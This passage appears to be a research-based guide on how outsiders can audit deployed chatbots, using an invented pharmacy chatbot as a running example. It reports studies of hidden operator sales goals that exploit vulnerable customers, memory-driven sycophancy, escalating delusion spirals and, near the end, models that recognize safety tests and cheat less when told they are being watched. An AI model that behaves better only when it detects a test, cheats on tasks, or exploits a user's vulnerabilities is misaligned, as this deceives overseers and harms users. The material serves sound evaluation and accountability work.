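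Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) point out in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* that even a complete and current prompt shows only what the developer wants the model to do. When Wang and colleagues added circulating prompts to API requests, the answers were on average no closer to those of the chat products.

A leaked prompt is most useful as a source of hypotheses. If it contains a suspicious line, a tester can send the same questions to the model's API with and without that line. If the bad answers appear only when the line is present, the line can cause them in that model, but the tester still can't be sure that it caused them in the product.

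### Detecting a hidden sales goal

An operator may also hide a commercial motive. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who is short of money and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 tries. When the system prompt included an instruction to promote the voucher, the assistant began its recommendation with "Considering how tight things are right now".

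The researchers wanted to know how often assistants exploit a customer's troubles in this way, and whether outsiders can detect it from the conversation. They tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions:

1. They asked the model 20 times to choose between two options, and kept the scenario only if it clearly preferred one.
2. They made the other option the operator's goal and put it in the system prompt. Some versions also told the model to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser.
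3. They sent pairs of customer messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now".
4. Two other models judged whether each of the 619,600 replies pushed the goal and whether it used the customer's situation to do so.

They then calculated how much more the goal increased exploitation of vulnerable customers than of the control customers in the matching messages:

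$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

Each $e$ is the share of replies that used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure.

Fourteen of the 15 models followed the goal. The nine open models pushed the operator's option in 13.9% of replies without a goal and in 54.1% with an open instruction. Their extra exploitation of vulnerable customers, $\tau$, was 10.4 percentage points for customers with money worries and 6.7 points for those with anxiety. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. The harm therefore depends on both the operator's prompt and the developer's model, and changing either could prevent most of it.

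The researchers also trained small models to detect exploitation and hidden goals. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a detector scores a random true case above a random false one, so 50 is no better than guessing. The results are for commercial models that the detectors had not seen in training.

| What the detector has to tell | Open instruction | Hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sales push exploits the customer's situation | 91.7 | 90.1 |
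| Whether a push comes from an operator's goal | 93.7 | 53.3 |

When the assistant hid its goal, the exploitation was still visible, but almost all the evidence pointing to the operator disappeared. Two people who judged 50 hidden-goal cases got 56% and 66% right. Training the detector on several kinds of instruction, including hidden goals, raised its score from 53.3 to 84.3. It did less well on methods of hiding the goal that it hadn't been trained on, and an outside auditor can't know which method an operator has used.

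As with automated graders, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms when hidden goals are rare, so an auditor shouldn't accuse an operator based on one flagged conversation.

The study is limited because its scenarios were invented, each conversation had a single reply, and the goal always went against the model's own preference. The two grading models also agreed less about exploitation than about pushing.

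Sending the paired messages to a real product gives a tester only two of the four rates in the formula, the ones with the operator's instructions in place. Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot uses customers' finances as a sales argument in 15% of replies to people who are short of money and 5% of replies to those who aren't. The chatbot is clearly responding to what customers disclose. To learn whether the chain's instructions cause the difference, someone would have to run the same chatbot without those instructions.

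### Confidential review of system prompts

Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms should require operators to register their commercial goals. Lin and colleagues propose a broader check, called Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance (AISPA). Developers would submit their prompts before launch to independent auditors, who would keep them confidential. Prompts that met the standard could earn a public certificate. Developers whose prompts failed would get a detailed report and advice on how to fix them.

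Companies give two main reasons for secrecy. Attackers can use a prompt to find ways around a product's safeguards, and competitors can copy its design. Confidentiality is meant to address both concerns, which Lin and colleagues accept as partly legitimate.

They tried the method on the 88 prompts they had collected. A language model proposed labels for individual instructions under eight headings, including honesty, privacy and manipulation. Trained annotators screened the labels, and an instruction counted as problematic only if three experts all agreed. At least one such instruction appeared in 34 of the 88 products. One was "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." The sample isn't representative, because it contains only leaked or published prompts.

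Customers could learn from a certificate that somebody independent had read the instructions, which they can't learn from the chatbot's answers. But Neumann, Sargeant and Singh warn that approving a prompt's wording may certify "intent rather than performance". A review before launch would also have missed the old lines that a later update restored to Grok in July. Auditors would need to check the text that actually reaches the model, and recheck it after changes.

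AISPA also leaves out instructions that define a product's core function. An operator could keep a sales goal out of the review by arguing that selling vouchers is its product's core function. The auditors would need a rule for such cases.

### What a controlled change can show

Testers of a finished product can't change its hidden instructions or filters, but they can change one detail of their input and keep everything else as constant as possible, as in the résumé studies.

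Suppose the journalist asks the pharmacy's chatbot about a second dose 100 times with "I feel very anxious" and 100 times with "I feel calm", each time in a new chat. The chatbot gives unsafe advice in 18 of the anxious chats and 6 of the calm ones. The 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The journalist should send the messages in random order and split both messages evenly across accounts. Otherwise, an update or an undisclosed trial could affect one message's results more than the other's.

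The test estimates this effect:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1, h] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_0, h]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and $x_1$ and $x_0$ are the two messages. $h$ stands for everything hidden: the model, the system prompt, the routing rules, the search tool and the filters. The journalist changes the message but not $h$. The result supports the claim that telling this chatbot you are anxious makes unsafe advice more likely. It doesn't show whether the cause is an instruction in the system prompt to reassure people, a router that sends emotional messages to a weaker model, or a tendency to please that the model learned in training.

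Outside testers can use some clues to narrow down the cause. If the effect disappears when the tester turns search off, search results are probably involved. A different model name on the screen suggests routing, and a refusal in exactly the same words every time suggests a filter. To confirm any of these, someone with access to the system has to change one layer and keep the others the same, as xAI did in its ablations.

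They also need records of what was running at the time. These records support what *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls traceability, the ability to reconstruct which configurations and decisions produced a system's behavior. The journalist can ask the chain for records showing what the system prompt said on the test dates, which model answered the anxious messages, and whether any test account was in a trial.

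## Testing for memory, personalization and long conversations

The journalist sent every anxious and calm message to the pharmacy's chatbot in a new chat. A regular customer may instead ask about a second dose at the end of a long conversation, from an account that already holds facts about their health. Besides the question itself, a chatbot may use:

| What carries over | Example | How a tester may control it |
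|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The customer has pushed for a second dose for ten messages | Start a new chat |
| Saved memories | "Has frequent migraines" | View, delete or switch off |
| Past chats | Last month's questions about painkillers | Delete or switch off |
| Custom instructions | "Keep answers short" | Edit or leave blank |
| Account details | Age, subscription, past purchases | Use a different account |

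*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data under EU privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had created 96% of the 2,050 memories without an explicit request. About half contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure, and 35% of the participants had health information in their memories. These shares are approximate because a language model did the labeling, and in a check of the labels for personal data, it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) points out that users can't easily tell which memories influenced a particular answer.

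A new account has none of this history. Testers like new accounts because they are all alike, so the Stanford team used them to compare APIs with chat products. But 65 of the 80 people in Dash and colleagues' study had at least one saved memory. All 80 were frequent users with at least 100 conversations each, so the share among all users may be lower. A test on new accounts shows what the pharmacy's chatbot tells first-time customers, and the journalist should describe it that way.

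### The same 13 prompts in 800 accounts

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) reports a field test in which 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied the answers into a survey. The survey told ChatGPT users to switch memory on and start a new chat for each prompt. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, such as films, restaurants or companies. The other four were two medical exam questions and two questions about ethics. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through APIs.

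Asked to suggest companies the user might like, the API recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91% of the time. In users' accounts, the figures were 35% and 37%. The answers from real accounts were more varied on all nine recommendation prompts. One of the study's measures of variety was entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is option $i$'s share of all the recommendations in 100 answers. $H$ is 1.61 if every answer lists the same five options and 6.21 if all 500 recommendations are different.

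The researchers then tried to imitate real users through the API. Their sock puppets were not accounts but pieces of text that they added before each question:

| Sock puppet | Text added | Variety of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| History | A random conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs | Less than in real accounts |
| RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) | A WildChat conversation on a similar subject | Less than in real accounts |
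| Profile | A short invented biography, such as that of a mayor working on public health | Usually more than in real accounts |

The profiles also came closest to real accounts on one of the medical questions. Real accounts received all four possible answers, and only the Profile sock puppet received a similar spread, though it got the right answer more often. But answers can be similarly varied without being similar to those real users get. An invented mayor, for example, may get unusual recommendations that no real user would.

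Wang, Ho and Koyejo also tested models on 514 exam questions, using ten simulated users of the History and Profile kinds. Scores varied more between simulated users than between repeated runs without any added text. Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any run without added text. Adding a user's chat history or biography can therefore lower a model's accuracy on unrelated questions.

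The field test has some weaknesses. Half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out, many because they didn't want to log in or found the chatbot slow. The researchers also checked 50 links to participants' chats. Of the 32 that worked and led to the right question, 27 contained a proper answer. Four of the 32 contained earlier conversation, although participants had been told to start afresh.

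### Separating memory from the product

The participants used chat products, so the drop from 93% to 35% mixes the effects of users' histories with those of the differences between an API and a product.

A tester can separate them with four conditions. The failure rates here are invented:

| Condition | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|
| A. API, no history | 4% |
| B. Pharmacy website, new account | 6% |
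| C. Pharmacy website, customer's account, memory off | 7% |
| D. Pharmacy website, customer's account, memory on | 12% |

The total difference splits into three parts:

$$D - A = (D - C) + (C - B) + (B - A)$$

Of the 8 percentage points, 5 come from memory, 1 from the rest of the customer's account, and 2 from using the website instead of the API. Someone who compared only A and D would attribute all 8 points to personalization.

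The tester should run all four conditions in the same period and randomly assign each account to start with memory on or off. Answers from one account tend to resemble each other, so 20 accounts with ten prompts each provide more information than two accounts with 100 prompts each. The system can also save test questions as memories, so the tester should use only a few per account and delete any new memories between questions.

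Turning memory off may not remove everything the chatbot has stored. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) created accounts for two invented people on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They worked 83 personal details into ordinary-looking conversations, then deleted the chats but kept the saved memory. ChatGPT's memory page showed about 40% of the details, but the page and the chatbot's answers together revealed 81%.

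The researchers then also deleted the saved memory and waited 48 hours. When they asked directly about each detail, ChatGPT still gave the right answer 26.7% of the time, Copilot 23.8%, Replika 13.4%, Claude 0.6% and Gemini never. They had chosen unusual details to prevent lucky guesses, though a chatbot could still guess some, such as whether a person lives with a partner.

They tested deleting memories, not turning memory off. If turning memory off also leaves information behind, conditions C and D will look too similar, and the tester will underestimate the effect of memory. To check, the tester can tell the chatbot about a rare allergy, turn memory off and ask what the allergy is. Asking "Do you remember my allergy?" is less reliable, because an assistant may claim to remember things it never stored, a failure that *OP-Bench* (2026) calls memory-level sycophancy.

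### Does memory make chatbots more agreeable?

Memory is more worrying if it makes a chatbot agree with a customer who is wrong about a medication dose than if it makes film recommendations more varied, which does no harm. Most experiments have found that memory can increase sycophancy, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and on how the model receives the memory.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 38 American students a chatbot to use for two weeks. They then asked five models for advice about personal quarrels, with and without information from each student's conversations. A memory profile (a summary of the user) increased agreement with the user by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Some models also became more agreeable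 after an invented conversation unrelated to the student, so part of the effect may come from adding any conversation at all.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study by researchers at Meta, included controls for this. They wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to draw agreement from a model that was talking to a particular invented person. They counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model should have corrected or challenged the user. These are the average changes across 14 models:

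| Text added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of the person | +6.97 |
| Profile of someone else | Almost none |
| Long conversation about science and coding | −1.45 |
| Profile, then the long science conversation | +2.42 |

Extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the increase. The profile had to fit the person, and it had the largest effect when it came directly before the message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The researchers describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of how often chatbots with memory fail in everyday use.

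The way a system stores memories can matter more than what the user said. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, and then asked the model a related question. They tested each model both with the whole earlier conversation and with notes from Mem0, MemOS and Zep, which are memory systems that developers can add to a model. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 abandoned an answer that it had got right without any history and switched to the user's mistaken view:

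| What GPT-5.2 received | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The researchers mainly blame the note-taking step, which tends to keep what the user believed and drop the assistant's correction. Mem0's rate on moral questions barely changed when the assistant had pushed back, but it fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user had also admitted the mistake. Memory could also help when the user had been right, with notes from the three systems leading models to correct 72% to 87% of their own wrong answers to moral questions.

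A tester who pasted old conversations into an API prompt would have missed most of this effect, because full conversations raised sycophancy far less than the notes did. However, the study doesn't show whether the memory features built into ChatGPT or Gemini work the same way. The increase was also small on science and medicine, which are closer to the pharmacy's subject.

Memory may even make models more willing to challenge users in some roles. Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. When given personal information, the models generally offered more emotional validation. They also challenged users' assumptions more when their role was to give advice, but abandoned their own positions more readily when they acted as a social peer.

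Results also depend heavily on which cases are tested. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on cases where stored memories could reinforce a user's biases. Like the Meta figures, that rate doesn't describe everyday use. These experiments measured agreement, so they don't show whether memory makes a chatbot more likely to give dangerous instructions that it would normally refuse.

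### Twenty turns with a simulated user

A long conversation can change a chatbot's behavior even without saved memory. Peter Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton University studied this in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, after news reports of people whose delusions grew during long exchanges with chatbots.

The conversations began with 14 opening messages taken from an existing test called SpiralBench. Five suggested mania or psychosis, five involved conspiracy theories, and four were open-ended explorations of subjects such as AI consciousness. Another language model, Kimi K2, was told to play a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking but not to start it. Each message opened a 20-turn conversation with GPT-4o and another with GPT-5, through both the API and ChatGPT, for a total of 56 conversations.

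For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied every message by hand between the two systems. They used new paid accounts and temporary chats so one conversation couldn't affect the next. With this setup, the study also couldn't test memory.

Two research assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3. The score for a behavior is the average total strength per turn:

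$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{14 \times 20}\sum_{c=1}^{14}\sum_{t=1}^{20} s_{c,t}$$

Here $s_{c,t}$ is the total strength of the behavior in turn $t$ of conversation $c$. One reply can contain several instances, so scores can exceed 3. The standard errors are in brackets:

| System | Harmful behavior | Helpful behavior | Suggesting outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.02 (0.01) |
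| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.37) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) | 1.50 (0.44) |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) | 0.85 (0.27) |

GPT-4o clearly behaved worse through the API. The gap in harmful behavior is 5.3, about 2.7 times its standard error if the two sets of conversations are independent. GPT-5's gap of 0.3 is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 within ChatGPT is much more certain, although GPT-5 still scored higher for sycophancy (0.78) than for pushing back (0.44).

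In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost the same average score for suggesting outside help, but the averages don't show when they suggested it. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5 started low and suggested help more often as the conversation went on. GPT-4o would have scored better on a test that stopped after five turns, although a user whose delusions are growing probably needs help more at the end.

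A short test would also have missed much of the difference in harmful behavior. In ChatGPT, the two models were about equally likely to reinforce delusions or escalate during the first few turns, but their behavior diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation. One research assistant wrote that GPT-4o had calmed the user at first, but "after around turn 7 it switched and started to escalate rapidly".

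The graders often disagreed. The correlation between their scores was 0.41 for individual behaviors in each turn and 0.52 for total harmful and total helpful behavior. They agreed fairly well on suggestions of outside help (0.68), but hardly at all on harmful advice (0.09). The findings about suggestions of outside help are therefore more reliable than those about harmful advice.

The main results held whichever grader the researchers used, including GPT-5. Averaging over hundreds of turns reduces the effect of random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a bias that the graders share. For example, the assistants who pasted messages into ChatGPT knew which model they were grading and may have expected GPT-5 to do better.

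### Why GPT-5's results reversed

Sam Paech, who created SpiralBench and is a co-author of the Princeton study, had run the same 14 openings through the API in August 2025. In those runs, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior. In early October, the Princeton team found more helpful than harmful behavior. GPT-5 graded both sets of results in this comparison.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the model's behavior changed between the tests, and the evidence favors that explanation. They used the alias gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI may have pointed to a new version in that time. GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, and a general change in the simulated user or the grading would probably have affected both models.

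But a change in the test could have affected only GPT-5, for instance if the two runs used different settings for it. In October, the simulated user and the tested models also ran through OpenRouter, a service that Scarso and colleagues stopped using because models scored differently there than through their providers' own APIs.

Saved transcripts would help separate these explanations. A tester could send the first part of an August conversation to the October model, ask for only the next reply, and have the old and new replies graded together with the dates hidden. If the new replies were still much better, neither the simulated user nor the grading could explain the reversal, because the user's messages would be identical and the grader wouldn't know which reply was newer. Different settings could still explain it, so the tester would also need a record of the August settings.

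### Four weeks with real users

Real users may change what they say as they get to know a chatbot, which makes changes in its behavior harder to interpret. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, a study of how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users. They had 98 donated conversations from Character.AI, 47 from Replika, and 386 from an experiment in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 with memory.

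A language model sorted the users' messages into five types, such as distress about outside events, inner distress and requests for help, and the replies into seven types, such as advice, follow-up questions and emotional validation. The researchers estimated $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of reply type $a$ after message type $s$. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would best explain a system's choices. Overall, the estimates were close to simple counts of how often each reply type followed each message type.

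When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was more likely to give advice than the other two chatbots. It also asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions over the four weeks. The estimated probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week for inner distress and 6 for distress about outside events. In a simpler analysis of the counts, only the decline for outside events was still significant.

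To find out whether users had caused the decline by talking about different things, the researchers made three checks:

1. They compared the mix of message types from week to week and found no detectable shift.
2. They recalculated each week's results as if users had sent the same mix of messages as in week 1:

$$\text{adjusted rate in week } w = \sum_s P_1(s)\,\pi_w(a \mid s)$$

Here $P_1(s)$ is the share of message type $s$ in week 1. The overall rate of follow-up questions fell by 6.3 points with this adjustment and by 6.2 points without it.

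3. A second model relabeled the conversations without seeing the first set of labels. It confirmed a related trend, a rise in replies that set boundaries, pushed back or referred users elsewhere.

These checks make a change in subject an unlikely explanation. They can't rule out changes within a type of message, because "I had a bad week" and a detailed account of a divorce may get the same label. Another possible explanation is that the chatbot asked fewer questions because its memory already contained the answers. The experiment had no comparison group without memory, which would have helped to test this.

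### Sock puppets, recruited users or donated histories

Sock puppet accounts give testers the most control and expose no real person's data. The journalist could create two sets of accounts with the pharmacy, one with a history of questions about strong headaches and the other with a history of questions about vitamins. The journalist could then ask about a second dose from both sets. The result would show whether that history changes the advice, but not how many customers have a similar history.

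This kind of testing is slow. Jarin and colleagues needed about 400 hours over two months to test five products with two invented people. They had to automate the websites because the APIs lack long-term memory, and they logged in by hand to get past security checks. They left out Grok because its bot detection blocked them, and Mistral's chatbot because free accounts allowed only about 25 messages a day.

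Recruited users have real histories, but they won't answer hundreds of prompts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo stopped at 13 prompts because more people dropped out of longer surveys. They paid $12 an hour. They needed only the answers, so participants could keep their memories private, but those who shared them got an extra $0.40. Jain and colleagues paid $75 for two weeks of use and a survey. More than 500 people completed the screening form, but only 38 were included in the analysis. Participants could delete exchanges they didn't want to share, and six did.

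Donated histories show what chatbots told people over weeks or months, but testers can't use them to ask new questions in the same account. They also expose more personal information than the other methods. A ChatGPT export can include saved memories and the messages that led to them, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used both to study risks to health privacy. The conversations may contain details about relatives and friends who never agreed to take part. Chu and colleagues received their transcripts with identifying details removed and did not publish them. Donors choose what to share, so a failure rate in donated chats doesn't apply to all users.

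To test the pharmacy's chatbot, the journalist should start with sock puppets that have two different histories on the chain's website. If the advice differs between them, the journalist could recruit a few dozen customers to each ask two or three of the same questions, with memory on and off where the site allows it. The journalist would need donated chat histories only to study how the advice develops over weeks of use, and could then ask customers for the relevant conversations instead of their whole accounts.

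## Reading a test that found no harm

Suppose the journalist also asks the pharmacy's chatbot 1,000 different questions about paracetamol for children, and it never recommends an adult dose. The chain can't use this test to support an advertisement that its chatbot never makes this mistake. Even a million safe answers wouldn't prove that, although a single adult dose would have disproved it. A null result, where a test finds no instance of the behavior being tested for, can only put an upper limit on how common the behavior is among questions like those in the test.

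### The rule of three

If the chatbot gives an unsafe answer with probability $p$, and the answers are independent, the chance that all $n$ answers are safe is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean test would happen less than 1 time in 20. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

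Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 safe answers, the bound is 0.3%. The Wilson interval gives 0.38%, because its upper limit leaves a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%.

At a rate of 0.3%, the chatbot would recommend an adult dose 3,000 times in a million similar conversations. Much lower rates could matter too. If it recommended an adult dose once in 10,000 conversations, the journalist would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests, while customers would get about 100 unsafe answers per million conversations. The journalist would need 3 million safe answers to lower the bound to one in a million.

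Repeating prompts weakens the bound. If the 1,000 answers came from 50 prompts used 20 times each, the bound could be as high as 6%, or 60,000 unsafe answers in a million. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt were 0.5, the bound would be about 3%. The journalist can't estimate that correlation from a test in which every answer was safe, so using the number of different prompts in the formula is safest.

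The bound also depends on how many unsafe answers the grader misses. If it misses half, the bound doubles to 0.6%. The journalist can check for this by slipping some answers with known dosage errors into the pile and counting how many the grader catches.

### Conditions that a test almost never meets

The rule of three applies only to questions like those in the test. Suppose the chatbot handles children's weights correctly in kilograms but sometimes mistakes pounds for kilograms. A child who weighs 40 pounds (18 kilograms) could then get a dose meant for someone more than twice as heavy. If the journalist's questions almost always use kilograms, the test will probably miss this fault, even if many parents use pounds.

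Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how far wrong an estimate can go in such a case. If a condition arises in a share $\varepsilon$ of test prompts, the number of prompts needed to meet it at least once with probability $1-\eta$ is about

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Testers can also use the rule of three to estimate how many prompts they need. They need about 3,000 test prompts for a 95% chance of encountering a condition that arises once in 1,000 prompts, and about 300,000 for one that arises once in 100,000.

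Smaller tests can give badly wrong estimates if the condition is rare in the test but common in real use. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except when the condition holds. The tester sends $m$ randomly drawn prompts and uses the answers to estimate the average harm in real use. Whatever method the tester chooses, its expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

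$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of real conversations in which the condition holds, and $L$ is the difference in average harm between conversations with and without the condition, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose parents use pounds in 20% of real conversations about children's doses ($\delta = 0.2$), and the chatbot then recommends an adult dose half the time and otherwise never ($L = 0.5$). Its true failure rate is 10%. If pounds appear in 1 of every 100,000 test prompts and the journalist sends 1,000, the bound is

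$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{4} \times 0.99999^{1000} \approx 0.025$$

That is an expected error of at least 2.5 percentage points, and the true minimum is higher. In 99% of such tests, pounds never come up, so the faulty chatbot gives the same answers as a safe one. A journalist who estimates 0% is right about the safe chatbot but 10 points too low for the faulty one. An estimate of 5% is off by 5 points for both, and no method can do much better. With 300,000 prompts, the bound falls to about 0.1 points.

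These are worst-case results. They apply to a real system only if it gives no hint of the fault when the condition is absent, the condition is much rarer in the test than in use, and the tester doesn't know to look for it. Srivastava says the results don't imply that typical models behave this way. In one of the paper's examples, developers test a self-driving car on very little snow and then sell it to someone in a snowy region. The mismatch is realistic, but a tester could easily think to test for snow. Harvey and colleagues had decided to test dialects, and with 36 prompts they found that Amazon's Rufus had trouble with questions lacking the verb "to be". A test in standard English would have missed this.

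Srivastava also considers testers who choose each prompt based on earlier answers. This doesn't help them if the harmful prompts are scattered without a pattern, but such prompts would be equally rare in real use, so the error testers are guaranteed to make is tiny. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could build a model whose harmful behavior no practical amount of black-box testing would reveal.

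### Models that recognize tests

A test that finds no harm can also mislead if the model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers have measured this ability to detect tests, called evaluation awareness, in several ways.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 test conversations and 333 real ones and asked them which were which. They used the same scale as Jiang and colleagues used for hidden-goal detectors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for tasks where the model acted as an agent. The two studies used different conversations, so they don't show how much the ability grew in a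 year.

These scores show what models can do when asked, not how often they think about tests unprompted. Models' written reasoning provides some evidence on that. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate at which it mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80%, according to Anthropic figures cited by Li and colleagues. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Written reasoning probably gives an undercount, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic described its Mythos 5 model's awareness of tests as "significant, and not always verbalized".

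When a test finds no harm, whether the model recognized the test matters only if recognition changes its behavior, and the evidence on that is mixed. When researchers weakened some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals for fake or suspicious content, it mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. That suggests its good behavior in tests partly depended on spotting them. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company said the model had often recognized the scenarios, so the company did not trust the results to reflect how the model would behave in real situations.

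More recently, Anthropic examined its models' internal activity for conversations in which awareness of a test had shaped a choice. It found this in 43% of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how the behavior changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

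In an outside experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The cheating rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognizes as a test could understate its cheating about fivefold.

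By contrast, Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI (2026), compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests checked how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false.

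A model may look safer than it is if it correctly guesses a test's purpose, or more dangerous if it guesses wrong. OpenAI could measure the gap between behavior in tests and in real use because it had records of real use. Outsiders usually can't. Kaplan mentions one outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

A model is probably less likely to recognize the journalist's questions about children's medicine as a test than an invented blackmail plot. The journalist can check by mixing the test conversations with real ones from volunteers and asking the model to pick out the tests. Li and colleagues reason that a model that can't do this when asked is unlikely to do it unprompted, although they assume it answers honestly. The real conversations should come from the same family of models as the test conversations. In their data,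 every model judged Claude's conversations more like real use, which would distort a comparison between tests of one company's model and real chats with another's.

### Providers that recognize testers

A provider could also treat testers differently, whatever their questions look like, because it knows which account each request comes from and can see patterns across many requests. Bot detection and routing may also unintentionally give an account that asks hundreds of dangerous questions different answers than a parent who asks one would get.

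Volkswagen deliberately made diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that detected a test and turned the full emissions controls on only while the test was running. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. On September 18, 2015, the EPA issued a notice accusing Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act. The notice covered about 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States since 2008, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

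Repeating the official test would only have produced more clean results. Regulators began investigating after researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organization, raised questions about the emissions of Volkswagen's cars in an independent analysis. Volkswagen admitted what it had done when regulators demanded an explanation.

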